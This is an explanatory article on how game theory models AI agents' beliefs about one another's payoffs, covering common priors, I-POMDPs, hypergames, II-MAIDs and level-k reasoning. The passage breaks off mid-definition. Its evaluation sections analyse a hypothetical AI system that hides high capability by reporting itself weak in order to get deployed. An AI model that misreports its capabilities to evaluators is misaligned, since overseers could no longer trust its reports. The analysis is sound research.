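# What AI agents believe about each other's payoffs

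## Payoffs, types and common knowledge

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. When agents that serve different principals trade, negotiate or share a resource, neither knows for certain what the other's goals are, so each has to act on a guess. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do, has had a standard treatment of such guesses since the late 1960s. It represents an agent's goals as payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is by the goals the agent acts on, and the guess as a probability distribution over the payoffs the other agent might have. Theorists call this a game of incomplete information. The standard treatment assumes a good deal about what the agents have in common, and how much of that holds for AI agents is an open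 question.

### A game with two kinds of agent

Two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. For example, cooperating might mean giving another firm's agent honest delivery dates, and defecting might mean padding them. An agent can be one of two types, whose payoffs differ in a single entry. An *assurance type* prefers to cooperate if the other agent does, while an *exploiting type* gains most by defecting on a cooperator.

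| The agent | The other agent | Payoff to an assurance type | Payoff to an exploiting type |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| defects | defects | 2 | 2 |

Let $p$ be the probability that an assurance type gives to the other agent cooperating. It expects $4p$ from cooperating and $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$ from defecting, so cooperating is better when $4p > 2 + p$, or $p > 2/3$. At $p = 0.6$, it expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. Defecting is then its best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about what the other will do, even though it prefers mutual cooperation and thinks the other will probably cooperate.

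An exploiting type expects $2 + 3p$ from defecting, which is more than $4p$ whatever $p$ is. It defects regardless of its beliefs.

So the outcome between two assurance types depends on $p$, which is hard to determine. If the other agent is an exploiting type, it will defect. If it is an assurance type, its choice depends on how likely it thinks the first agent is to cooperate, which depends on what type it thinks the first agent is and what it thinks the first agent believes about it.

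### Types and the common prior

In a two-player game with incomplete information, each player has a first-order belief, which is a probability distribution over the other's payoffs. It also has a second-order belief about the other's first-order belief, a third-order belief about the other's second-order belief, and so on without end. Beliefs above the first order are called higher-order beliefs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress up to that time. The number of beliefs at each order grows with the number of players. In a group of ten agents, each needs nine first-order beliefs and 81 second-order ones.

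Harsanyi's solution was to combine everything an agent privately knows that matters to the game, usually its payoffs and its beliefs, into one object, the agent's *type*. He then imagined that chance deals out the types before play begins, from a probability distribution that every player knows, and that each player sees only its own type. The players' uncertainty is then like that of poker players, who cannot see each other's hands but all know the deck and the rules, and game theory already had tools for poker. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs. He replaced this with a game that starts with four random draws. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the two draws that concern itself and knows the joint distribution of all four. It can then use conditional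 probability to work out its beliefs about the rival's costs and about the rival's beliefs, so nobody has to write down the infinite sequence of beliefs about beliefs.

An agent may be unsure of its opponent's abilities as well as its goals. Harsanyi treated an action the opponent cannot take as one with a payoff so low that the opponent would never choose it, so uncertainty about abilities can also be modelled as uncertainty about payoffs.

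The *common prior* is the single probability distribution from which chance deals the types, and all the agents' beliefs derive from it. Harsanyi's condition requires the beliefs of an agent of a given type about the others to equal this distribution's conditional probabilities given that type. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, say less formally that the agents' probabilities differ only because their information differs, as if they had all started with the same information and opinions and then learned different things.

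This condition is strong, and Harsanyi knew that some sets of beliefs fail it. He planned an extension for those cases, but most later work kept the condition. Stephen Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995, online 2008), asked why economists had been so willing to let people differ in their tastes but so unwilling to let them differ in their probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) still describes the assumption as frequently made. It credits the common prior with several founding results and with making applied problems tractable, and notes that critics find it implausible or even meaningless as an account of what players believe. Models without a common prior exist, but they are less simple.

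### Equilibrium with unknown payoffs

A strategy is a rule that says what an agent does after every possible history. In the cooperation game an agent learns only its own type before it acts, so a strategy $s_i$ for agent $i$ names one action for each type $t_i$ the agent might have. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each type does best given the others' strategies and its beliefs about their types. Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff, $P$ for the common prior, and the subscript $-i$ for everyone except $i$. The condition is that for every agent $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a_i$,

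$$\sum_{t_{-i}} P(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(s_i(t_i),\,s_{-i}(t_{-i});\,t_i\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}} P(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(a_i,\,s_{-i}(t_{-i});\,t_i\big).$$

The left side is the payoff an agent of type $t_i$ expects from following its strategy, averaged over the other agents' possible types. The right side is the payoff it would expect from switching to $a_i$ while the others keep their strategies.

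Suppose the common prior makes each agent an assurance type with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and each agent cooperates if it is an assurance type and defects if it is an exploiting type. An assurance type then faces a cooperator with probability 0.9, so it expects 3.6 from cooperating and 2.9 from defecting. An exploiting type never has a reason to cooperate. Neither type has a reason to switch, so the strategies form an equilibrium. An assurance type still has a 0.1 chance of meeting an exploiting type and getting nothing.

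Now try "always defect" for both. An assurance type faces certain defection, and would get 0 by cooperating instead of 2. It has no reason to switch either, so universal defection is an equilibrium too, under the same prior and the same payoffs. (There is a third, in which assurance types cooperate at random about 74% of the time. That brings the overall chance of cooperation to exactly 2/3 and leaves them indifferent.)

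With a common prior of 0.5, the cooperative equilibrium disappears, because even if every assurance type cooperated, the chance of meeting a cooperator would be only one half. Two assurance types that meet therefore defect and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if they had known whom they were facing. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes equilibrium payoffs in such games as often inefficient compared with what fully informed players would get.

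### Beliefs about beliefs

So far each agent has been right about the other's beliefs. Suppose agents A and B are both assurance types, and each gives probability 0.9 to the other being one. With a common prior of 0.9, that was enough to make cooperation possible. But now suppose A is also sure that B gives only probability 0.5 to A being an assurance type, and B is sure that A gives only 0.5 to B being one.

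A can reason that B will defect whatever its type. If B is an exploiting type, it defects. If B is an assurance type, A assumes it sees an even chance of facing an exploiting type, so B cannot expect cooperation with a probability above 0.5, which is less than the 2/3 it needs. A therefore does better to defect too, and B reasons the same way about A. Both want mutual cooperation, and both correctly think the other probably wants it too. Each is mistaken only about the probability the other assigns to facing an exploiting type, yet they end with 2 each instead of 4.

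These beliefs could not have come from a common prior that gives this pair of agents any weight. Under such a prior, each agent would assign some probability to the true situation, but A assigns zero probability to B's figure being 0.9, its actual value. Assuming a common prior of this kind therefore rules out the failure.

One remedy would be to make the two figures of 0.9 common knowledge between the agents. A fact is *mutual knowledge* if everyone knows it, and *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has privately learned that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud to the class, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common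 knowledge.

Such an announcement can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two diners both have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, which both already know, and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped their face. Neither diner moves at the first ring. Each then realizes that the other would have wiped at once on seeing a clean face, so their own must be messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have worked this out.

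Theorists informally assume that the situation a Bayesian game represents is common knowledge among the players, as Battigalli (2023) states in the lecture notes *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*. This common knowledge includes the possible types, each type's payoffs and the prior. An agent may be unsure of another agent's type, but not of any of these.

### Payoffs and strategies

Suppose it is common knowledge between A and B that both are assurance types, so neither doubts the other's payoffs. They still do not know what to do, because the payoffs support cooperation if each expects cooperation and defection if each expects defection. Each agent knows the other's payoffs (what it wants) but not its strategy (what it will do), so $p$, the probability it assigns to the other cooperating, can still be anything from 0 to 1.

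An agent that has watched its partner cooperate a thousand times may also have $p$ close to 1 and no idea of the partner's payoffs. For a single choice, it needs only $p$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) cites an argument by Kadane and Larkey that in a game played once, a player can ignore all its opinions except the one about its opponent's behaviour. Payoffs matter because they help to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet. If defecting would end the other's cooperation, an exploiting type can have good reason to cooperate through a long series of games and defect only in the last. The record of a thousand rounds would look the same for both types.

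Aumann and Brandenburger showed what two agents must know to guarantee that their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best responses to one another. Besides knowing both agents' payoffs, each must know that the other is rational, in the sense of maximising its expected payoff, and know the other's *conjecture*, its belief about what its opponent will do. This knowledge must be mutual but need not be common. For three or more agents, their theorem also requires a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. Their examples show that the guarantee fails if any of these conditions is missing, though agents may still reach an equilibrium by accident.

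### Where AI agents depart from the picture

An agent's instructions are often hidden from the agents it deals with. A buyer's agent, for example, may have a price ceiling in its prompt that its principal wants to keep from the seller. Harsanyi's scheme handles this well, since types represent private information. The 0.9 is harder to justify. Harsanyi suggested thinking of the players as drawn from populations whose make-up everyone knows, with the probabilities that an outside observer would assign given exactly the information that all the players share. It is hard to say who that observer would be for agents from different developers. Two companies that train on different data and keep their methods secret have no evident reason to arrive at the same figure for how many of the agents in circulation are exploiting types, let alone to know each other's figure. How much their figures differ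 in practice would have to be measured.

The agents may also disagree about which game they are in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a human tests whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly. The human can see those abilities directly and will deploy only an honest system. The system wants to be deployed, but it believes that the test is for dangerous capabilities, that the human sees only its report, and that the human shares this view of the test. A highly capable system therefore claims to be weak. The human sees that this is a lie and refuses to deploy the system, though a truthful report would have got it deployed. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either the real game or the one the system believes it is playing.

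Harsanyi assumed that every player knows its own type, though he let players be ignorant of parts of their own payoffs and average over the possibilities. That assumption may fail for an agent that learned its behaviour from data. Such an agent acts on whatever tendencies training left in it, and these may differ from its instructions and from anything it would report about itself. A second agent could then be right about what the first agent's principal wants but wrong about the payoffs that drive the first agent. Could it infer those payoffs from behaviour, and how much behaviour would it need to see?

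It is not obvious that a neural network has beliefs in the sense the theory requires. Harsanyi defined a player's subjective probabilities by the player's own choices, so his definition doesn't require examining the network's internals. If an agent with assurance payoffs cooperates, it acts as though $p$ were at least 2/3. But a single choice is weak evidence of a belief, and attributing a belief to the agent is meaningful only if its choices are consistent with each other. For example, cutting the payoff for mutual defection from 2 to 1 lowers the threshold for cooperating from 2/3 to 1/2, so an agent that put the chance of cooperation at 0.6 would defect in the original game and cooperate in the altered one. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained agents are that consistent, and whether anything inside the network corresponds to the 0.6.

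## Formal models of what agents believe about each other

Harsanyi's types let a theorist refer to an agent's endless beliefs about beliefs without writing them out. Someone who builds an agent has to decide how many of these beliefs it will represent explicitly and at what level it will stop. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Most of their models don't assume a common prior, which makes it harder to say what a rational agent should do.

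### The recursive modelling method

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, start from one agent that has to choose an action now. Its knowledge takes the form of a tree. At the top is the agent's own payoff table. Below it are the payoff tables the other agent might have, each with a probability, and below those are the tables the other agent might ascribe to the first. A branch ends where the agent runs out of information. There it uses a *no-information model*, which gives every action the same probability. A branch can also end in a *sub-intentional model*, which predicts behaviour without treating the other party as rational. (If the "agent" might be a piece of furniture, this model predicts that it will stay put.)

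The agent solves the tree from the bottom up. In the paper's example, robots R1 and R2 gather information at a hazardous site. An observation from point P1 is worth 2 and one from point P2 is worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either gathers, but each loses some payoff for its own travel. R1 loses 1 by going to P1 and 2 by going to P2, while R2 loses 2 by going to P1 and 1 by going to P2. Trees stand between R2 and P2, and R1 believes there is only a 0.1 probability that R2 can see that P2 is there.

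R1 does not know what R2 expects it to do, so it assumes that R2 thinks all of R1's actions are equally likely. If R2 cannot see P2, it stays put, because its expected payoff is 1 for staying put, since R1 may do the observing, and 0 for going to P1. If R2 can see P2, it goes there for an expected payoff of about 3.7, which is more than either alternative. R1 therefore expects R2 to go to P2 with probability 0.1 and to stay put with probability 0.9. R1's own expected payoffs are 1.4 for P1, 2 for P2 and 0.4 for staying put, so it goes to P2. If R1 thought the probability that R2 can see P2 was more than 1/4, it would go to P1 instead.

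The method always produces an answer, and it works whether or not R2 really thinks about R1 in the way R1 supposes. But the answer can depend heavily on how the tree ends, even if it ends with equal probabilities, which look like a neutral way to represent ignorance. In the cooperation game, suppose that A is an assurance type and ends its tree by assuming that B has no information about A. In A's model, B then gives A a 0.5 chance of cooperating, which is below the 2/3 that even an assurance type needs in order to cooperate. So A predicts that B will defect, and defects too, however sure it is that B is an assurance type.

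The tree also grows exponentially with its depth, and the method has no rule for revising it after watching the other agent act.

### Interactive POMDPs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, added learning and planning over time. They built on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent in a world it cannot fully see. At each step, the agent acts, the state of the world changes with known probabilities, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state. The agent holds a probability distribution over the possible states and uses Bayes' rule to update it after each observation. A POMDP represents any other agent only as noise in how the state changes.

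An *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, enlarges agent A's state to a pair $(x, m)$, where $x$ is the state of the physical world and $m$ is a model of agent B. The model can be a simple rule, such as that B acts at random, or a full type, with B's payoffs, abilities and beliefs, which may include beliefs about A. If the model is a type, A assumes that B does whatever is best given that type.

Suppose A has belief $b$, takes an action and observes $o_A$. If it treats B as rational, its new belief is

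$$b'(x',m')\propto\sum_{x,m} b(x,m)\sum_{a_B}\Pr(a_B\mid m)\,T(x'\mid x,a)\,O_A(o_A\mid x',a)\sum_{o_B}O_B(o_B\mid x',a)\,\mathbf{1}\big[m'=\mathrm{upd}(m,a_B,o_B)\big].$$

Here $a$ is the pair of actions, $T$ gives the probabilities of changes in the world, and $O_A$ and $O_B$ give the probabilities of what each agent observes. A goes through every state and model it thought possible, predicts what B would do under that model, and checks how well the result fits what A has just observed. In the last sum, which has no counterpart in an ordinary POMDP, A considers everything B might have observed and works out how B would have updated its beliefs. The bracket equals 1 if that update turns $m$ into $m'$, and 0 otherwise. B's beliefs can change in this way, but its payoffs and abilities stay fixed. The sign $\propto$ means that A rescales the results to add up to 1.

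The paper's example is a game with two agents and two doors. One door has a prize behind it, and the other has a tiger. Opening the first gives a payoff of 10, and opening the second gives −100. An agent can also listen for a growl, which has a payoff of −1. The growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position resets at random. Each agent can also hear the other's door creak, with 90% accuracy.

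Suppose neither agent knows at first where the tiger is, A knows this about B, and both listen. A hears a growl on the left and no creak, so it gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left. A also knows that B heard a growl, but not from which side. A gives probability $0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$ to B having heard it on the left, in which case B also gives the left probability 0.85. If B looks only one step ahead, it opens a door once it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, and a second growl from the same side would make it that sure. A can therefore expect that B may open a door after the next round of listening, which would make everything A has heard useless. If A instead treated B as constant noise, it would expect a door to open just as often in the first round as in the third.

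Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that modelling the other agent in this way gives an expected payoff at least as high as treating it as noise, and usually higher. But an agent calculates these payoffs from its own beliefs, so the comparison assumes that its models of the other agent are sound.

Each I-POMDP describes the situation from one agent's point of view, so A and B need not share a prior. The framework assumes that agents cannot directly observe or change each other's models, so A can influence B's beliefs only through actions that B might notice. A software agent that could read another's prompt or write to its memory would violate this assumption.

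No algorithm can compute the exact solution in finite time when beliefs are nested infinitely, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the depth of nesting. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models, and so on. If an agent considers at most $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem requires solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Even ordinary POMDPs are PSPACE-hard with a finite horizon, which means that no efficient general method is known, and no algorithm can solve all POMDPs with an infinite horizon.

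In exchange, the agent does not need an equilibrium or have to assume common knowledge, which Gmytrasiewicz presents as the point of the approach in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*. A game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, as the cooperation game does, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if it thinks the others will depart from it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether agents that reason in their way would end up in an equilibrium.

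### Networks of influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem whose nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows into a chance or payoff node show what it depends on, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, includes the decisions and payoffs of several agents.

Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, link several influence diagrams together. Each diagram, or block, is one mental model of the game, and special chance nodes hold the probabilities that an agent assigns to another agent using each block to decide. For example, Alice, a baseball manager, must decide whether to try to steal a base at the same moment that Bob, the opposing manager, decides whether to guard against a steal. Experts have publicly told Alice to steal and Bob to guard. Bob thinks that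 Alice will automatically follow the advice with probability 0.7, and that with probability 0.3 she will choose her best response to what she believes about him. Alice thinks the same about Bob. One block contains the full game, and two small blocks each contain a manager who automatically follows the advice. Each manager believes that the other uses the full-game block with probability 0.3, so that block links back to itself, and the network can represent "I think that you think that I think" as a loop without cutting it off.

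Accounts differ on whether these networks need a common prior. Foxabbott and colleagues describe them as assuming one, but Gal and Pfeffer say the assumption can be relaxed, and their examples support this. In one, Bob is certain that a runner is slow, Alice is certain that he is fast, and each believes the other holds the opposite view. These beliefs, like the mistaken second-order beliefs in the cooperation game, could not come from a common prior that gave the situation a positive probability.

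The networks can express the same situations as Bayesian games, often much more compactly. A Bayesian game written out in full needs a joint distribution over the other agents' types for every type of every agent, and the size of each distribution grows exponentially with the number of agents. A network can break the distribution into small pieces. It also distinguishes what agents want from what they believe about chance events. In a Bayesian game, two types of an agent may have different payoffs because they want different things or because they want the same thing but disagree about some chance event, and the payoffs alone don't show which. A network puts disagreements about chance events in separate blocks.

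Gal and Pfeffer also separate an agent's best response from what it actually does. Bob might believe there is a 0.3 probability that he will give in to pressure on the second pitch, and he can allow for that when he decides what to do on the first. The model can therefore represent agents that are not fully rational, but solving it still means computing an equilibrium. The solver has to convert the whole network into one large diagram, whose size at worst grows in proportion to the number of agents, the number of blocks and the size of each block.

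### Hypergames

In a *hypergame*, each agent has its own version of the game, made up of the players it thinks are involved, the actions it thinks each player has, and how it thinks each player ranks the outcomes. Peter Bennett introduced the idea in 1977 to analyse past conflicts. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reviews 49 later studies, including work on cybersecurity and robotics.

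In one example of a hypergame, two agents play rock-paper-scissors, but agent 2 does not know that scissors exists. Agent 2 sees a game in which paper never loses, so it plays paper. In a *first-level* hypergame, agent 1 does not realise that agent 2 sees a different game, so it can do no better than choose among all three actions at random. In a *second-level* hypergame, at least one agent knows that the views differ. If agent 1 knows this, it plays scissors and wins. Hypergame theorists call what happens to agent 2 a *strategic surprise*. A *third-level* hypergame adds what one agent thinks another believes about a third party's game.

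Hypergames make it easy to describe an agent that has never considered some action or player. They usually rank outcomes instead of assigning numerical payoffs, so the modeller doesn't have to say how much better one outcome is than another. However, some questions can't be answered from rankings alone. In the cooperation game, an assurance type with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 needs a 2/3 chance that the other agent will cooperate, but this threshold can't be calculated from the order of the payoffs. One variant, the *hypergame normal form*, reintroduces numbers by letting an agent put weights on the strategies its opponent might be using.

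The standard equilibrium for hypergames requires the agents' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every agent's version of the game. The rock-paper-scissors example has no such equilibrium under the usual payoffs, because the only Nash equilibrium in agent 1's game has agent 2 playing scissors a third of the time, and scissors isn't in agent 2's game. So the standard equilibrium may not exist in just the kind of case that hypergames were meant to describe.

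Trencsenyi and colleagues found that working systems often used simplified versions of hypergame theory, and that the field lacked a formal language that agents could use to describe hypergames. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) proposes a small vocabulary for this and includes logic programs that solve example scenarios.

### Influence diagrams without a common prior

Foxabbott and colleagues wanted to let agents disagree about the structure of the game, as in a hypergame, while keeping probabilities and payoffs. Their *incomplete-information MAID*, or II-MAID, consists of a set of agents $N$, a set of models $\mathcal{S}$, and the correct model $S^*$ from that set. Each model $S$ contains an influence diagram of the game and, for every agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over the models in $\mathcal{S}$.

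The definition is circular on purpose. A model covers what each agent believes about which model is correct, and those models cover further beliefs, so a small set can hold an infinite hierarchy. An agent may give the correct model no probability at all. The one requirement is a *coherence condition*:

$$P_i^S\big(\{S'\in\mathcal{S} : P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\big)=1 .$$

This means that an agent gives probability 1 to models in which its own beliefs are the ones it actually has. It can still be wrong about the game and about the other agents.

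Two models are enough to represent a hypothetical evaluation in which an AI system misunderstands what a human is testing. In the correct model, $S^H$, the human is testing for honesty. In the other, $S^A$, the human is testing for dangerous capabilities. In $S^H$, the human is certain that $S^H$ is correct, while the AI system is certain that $S^A$ is. In $S^A$, both are certain that $S^A$ is correct. The AI system therefore believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and that this is common knowledge.

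No common prior fits these beliefs. If $p$ were a common prior, the probability it gave to any model $S'$ would have to equal the average probability that each agent gives to $S'$:

$$p(S')=\sum_{S\in\mathcal{S}}P_i^S(S')\,p(S)\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

The AI system gives $S^H$ probability zero in both models, so $p(S^H)$ would have to be zero. The prior would then rule out the true situation, even though the human is certain of it. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that, among all possible systems of beliefs, those that fit a common prior form a set of measure zero. Roughly, this means that a system picked at random would almost never fit a common prior. But real agents' beliefs are not picked at random, and agents trained on similar data might agree far more often than this result suggests.

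Foxabbott and colleagues proved that II-MAIDs are equivalent to a kind of extensive-form game (a game drawn as a tree of moves) with incomplete information and no common prior. They gave procedures for converting each into the other that preserve every agent's expected payoffs. The equivalence holds at the *interim stage*, when the agents already have their beliefs. Harsanyi's scheme also has an earlier stage, in which chance draws the agents' types, but without a common prior there is no distribution to draw them from. The equivalence implies that a Nash equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many models and actions and no agent forgets what it knew or did.

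### The evaluation in numbers

The AI system is highly capable with probability 0.1, and it knows whether it is. It reports either high or low capability, and the human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 0 for not deploying it, and the human's payoff for deploying it depends on which game they are in.

| | What the human sees | Deploying pays the human 1 if | Deploying pays the human −5 if |
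|---|---|---|---|
| The real game | the capability and the report | the report is honest | the report is dishonest |
| The game the AI system believes in | only the report | the capability is low | the capability is high |

In the real game, the human deploys the system if its report is honest, so the system should always tell the truth, which would earn it a payoff of 1 every time. In the game the system believes it is playing, it should always report low capability. A human who saw only the report and expected the system to do this would still deploy it, because the expected payoff is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$, compared with 0 for refusing.

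So the system always reports low capability. Nine times out of ten this is true, and the human deploys it. Otherwise it is hiding a high capability, which the human can see, and the human refuses. The system expected a payoff of 1 but gets $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average, and the human gets 0.9 instead of the 1 that honesty would have given. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game, because the system could do better by telling the truth. Nor is it an equilibrium of the game the system believes in, because there the human cannot see the capability and so could not refuse only the highly capable systems.

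In a Nash equilibrium of the II-MAID as a whole, each agent's strategy must cover what it would do in every model, including those it considers impossible. Suppose the human would deploy honest systems in the real game and toss a coin in the game the AI system believes in. The human is certain that the second game isn't real, so nothing the human would do there affects the human's expected payoff. The AI system expects the coin toss, so it gains nothing by changing its report, and reporting low capability is a best response. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

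Foxabbott and colleagues object that the AI system has no reason to expect a coin toss. It thinks the human is rational and believes in the capability test, and such a human would deploy a system that always reported low capability. Nash equilibrium requires each agent to respond well to the others' strategies, even if those strategies don't make sense given what the agent thinks the others believe. With a common prior, some versions of equilibrium rule out such strategies.

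### Recursive best response

The recursive modelling method cuts off the hierarchy of agents' beliefs about each other at a finite depth and solves it from the bottom up. At depth 0, every agent but one has a fixed strategy, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem. The solution to that problem becomes a fixed strategy one level up, and the process repeats until it reaches the real game.

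In the evaluation example this takes three steps. At the bottom, the AI system thinks that the human expects truthful reports.

1. The AI system works out what such a human would do in a capability test. A report of low capability would mean a payoff of 1 from deploying, and a report of high capability would mean −5. The human would therefore deploy the system only if it reported low capability.
2. Given that, the AI system's best response is always to report low capability. It expects the human to deploy it every time.
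3. The real human has modelled all of this correctly and expects the system always to report low capability. The human can see the true capability, so the best response is to deploy the system only when the report is honest.

This gives the outcome that seemed natural, without arbitrary coin tosses. Foxabbott and colleagues say that the solution respects common knowledge of rationality, but the lowest level is an exception, because truthful reporting there is an assumption rather than a best response. This assumption can change the outcome. Suppose the probability of a highly capable system were doubled to 0.2, and the AI system thought that the human expected it always to report low capability. Deploying it after such a report would then be worth $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ to the human, who would refuse, so the system would gain nothing by hiding its capability. If the lowest level assumed truthful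 reports instead, the system would still hide it.

The method also requires an agent to have assigned nonzero probability to every situation it might face. An agent that observes something all its models rule out gets no guidance from the method.

Foxabbott and colleagues say that II-MAIDs, unlike I-POMDPs, let agents disagree about the structure of the game. But Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, describe I-POMDPs as general enough to include hypergames. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A type in an I-POMDP includes the agent's own account of what its actions do and what it can observe, so it can already include some mistaken beliefs about the game.

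### Level-k reasoning and the limits of depth

Behavioural economists use a simpler version of the same idea to describe how people play games. In *level-k* reasoning, a level-0 player follows a fixed rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, a player responds to a mixture of all the levels below its own. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level, citing evidence that people seldom reason further.

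In the cooperation game, level 0's behavior matters more than the number of levels. If level 0 tosses a coin, a level-1 assurance type defects, and so does every type at every higher level. If level 0 always cooperates, a level-1 assurance type cooperates, and so do assurance types at every higher level that give probability 0.9 to facing another assurance type.

In rock-paper-scissors, on the other hand, every extra step of reasoning changes the best move. Gal and Pfeffer imagine a program that predicts Alice's next move from the history of play. If it predicts rock, Bob should play paper. If Alice foresees this, she should play scissors. If Bob foresees that, he should play rock, and if Alice foresees that in turn, she should play paper. Reasoning further helps Bob only if Alice has reasoned exactly as far as he thinks she has. If Alice just plays rock, Bob wins by thinking one step ahead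 but only ties by thinking three steps ahead.

Gal and Pfeffer built a player that estimated Alice's depth during play, and ran it against ten top programs from an international competition. It beat all of them over ten matches of 3,000 rounds each. However, they had switched off the competition winner's fallback to random play when losing, because it would have hidden that program's reasoning. They had also limited the rivals to using the last 100 rounds, although their own player used only the last four.

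That player could consider every depth because the replies repeat after three steps. In general, an agent of limited depth cannot correctly model a deeper one. A level-1 agent models others only as level-0 or simpler, so a level-2 opponent is not among the possibilities it considers, and updating by Bayes' rule cannot add it, whatever the evidence. An agent with one more level has the same problem with opponents deeper than itself. To model an opponent that fully models it, an agent would have to contain a model of itself, including that very model. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, two results about the limits of systems that refer to themselves.

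Alon and colleagues simulated what a deeper agent can do with this advantage. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks that the sender either makes random offers or is a simple bargainer that raises its offers after a refusal. The receiver gains by refusing a bargainer's low offers, but refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so it accepts whatever a random sender offers. The deeper sender knows how the receiver reasons, so it opens with a generous offer that no bargainer would make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random, and the sender then cuts its offers. Depending on its payoffs, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, and the receiver never realized that the offers weren't random.

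The trick worked because the receiver believed the sender might be random. Without that belief, the sender would have needed another type worth imitating. Alon and colleagues also showed that a shallow agent can defend itself. It can compare the offers and payoffs it gets with those its models predict, and if the gap is too large, conclude that it is facing something it has no model of. It can then stop trusting its models and switch to a defensive strategy that lowers the opponent's payoff from exploiting it. In their simulations this led to more equal outcomes, though the agent still did not know what its opponent was doing.

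### A belief that can be separated out

These models all treat a belief as a separate part of the agent. In an I-POMDP it is the distribution $b$, and in an II-MAID it is $P_i^S$. A modeller can change this distribution without changing the agent's payoffs, then calculate how the agent's behaviour will change. The coherence condition also requires the agent to know this distribution.

A neural network trained to choose good actions uses its weights to turn observations into actions, and it may not represent its goals separately from what it expects others to do. I-POMDPs can represent such an agent with a sub-intentional model, which can be any computable rule that turns a history of observations into probabilities of actions. But such a rule contains no payoffs, so it gives no basis for predicting how the agent would behave if its beliefs changed and its goals stayed the same.

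There is some reason to think that capable agents have something like beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which copes well with changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Such a model would be a belief about how the world works, but the result doesn't show that an outsider could find it inside the network or that it would include other agents' beliefs. Finding out whether language models hold beliefs that researchers can read requires experiments.

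## When agents start from different priors

Models without a common prior can represent agents that disagree, but they do not explain how the agents' builders might avoid the disagreement. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), Jesse Clifton argues that principals who deploy agents separately must solve two problems. Their agents may play strategies from different equilibria, which he calls the *equilibrium selection problem*. The agents may also have different priors about each other's private information, which he calls the *prior selection problem*. Both problems can remain even if the principals agree on what a good outcome would be.

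### The learning game

Clifton treats deployment as a game between the principals. Each principal makes a single move, choosing an agent, and the agents then act for the rest of time. He assumes each agent pursues exactly what its principal values, so any bad outcome comes from how the agents interact.

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, define this game formally. A principal's move is a *learning algorithm* $\sigma_i$, a rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into a policy for choosing its next action. The algorithm includes whatever the agent uses to form beliefs about others. Let $V_i(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be principal $i$'s long-run average payoff. The pair of algorithms is a *learning equilibrium* if neither principal could do better by deploying something else:

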